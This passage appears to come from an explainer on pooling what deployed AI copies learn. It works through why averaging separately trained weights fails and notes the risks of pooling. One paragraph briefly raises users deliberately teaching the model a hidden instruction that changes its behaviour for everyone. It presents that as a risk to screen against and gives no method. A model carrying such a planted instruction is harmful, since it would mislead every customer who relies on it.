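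Combining separately trained copies is also difficult. In the two-weight network from the section on forgetting, both weights start at 1. One copy learns that inputs of 1 and 0 should give 3, so its weights become 3 and 1. Another learns that inputs of 1 and 1 should give 0, so its weights become 0 and 0. Averaging them gives weights of 1.5 and 0.5, so the merged network outputs 1.5 and 2 instead of 3 and 0. Weights of 3 and −3 would get both right, but the developer can find them only by training on both examples together. Patel expects developers to solve merging eventually. Training on everyone's experience together avoids merging, but requires records that many customers won't share.

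The diminishing returns that Patel expected from additional copies would probably set in later for jobs with many rare problems.

Pooling can spread mistakes as easily as skills. When a junior accountant picks up a bad habit, only one firm has to correct it, but a bad habit learned by the central model could reach every customer in the next update, and other copies would be unlikely to catch it. Patel also worries that users could deliberately teach the model something harmful, such as a hidden instruction that changes its behaviour for everyone. Developers would have to screen the lessons and test each update before releasing it, which would take away some of the speed that makes pooling attractive.
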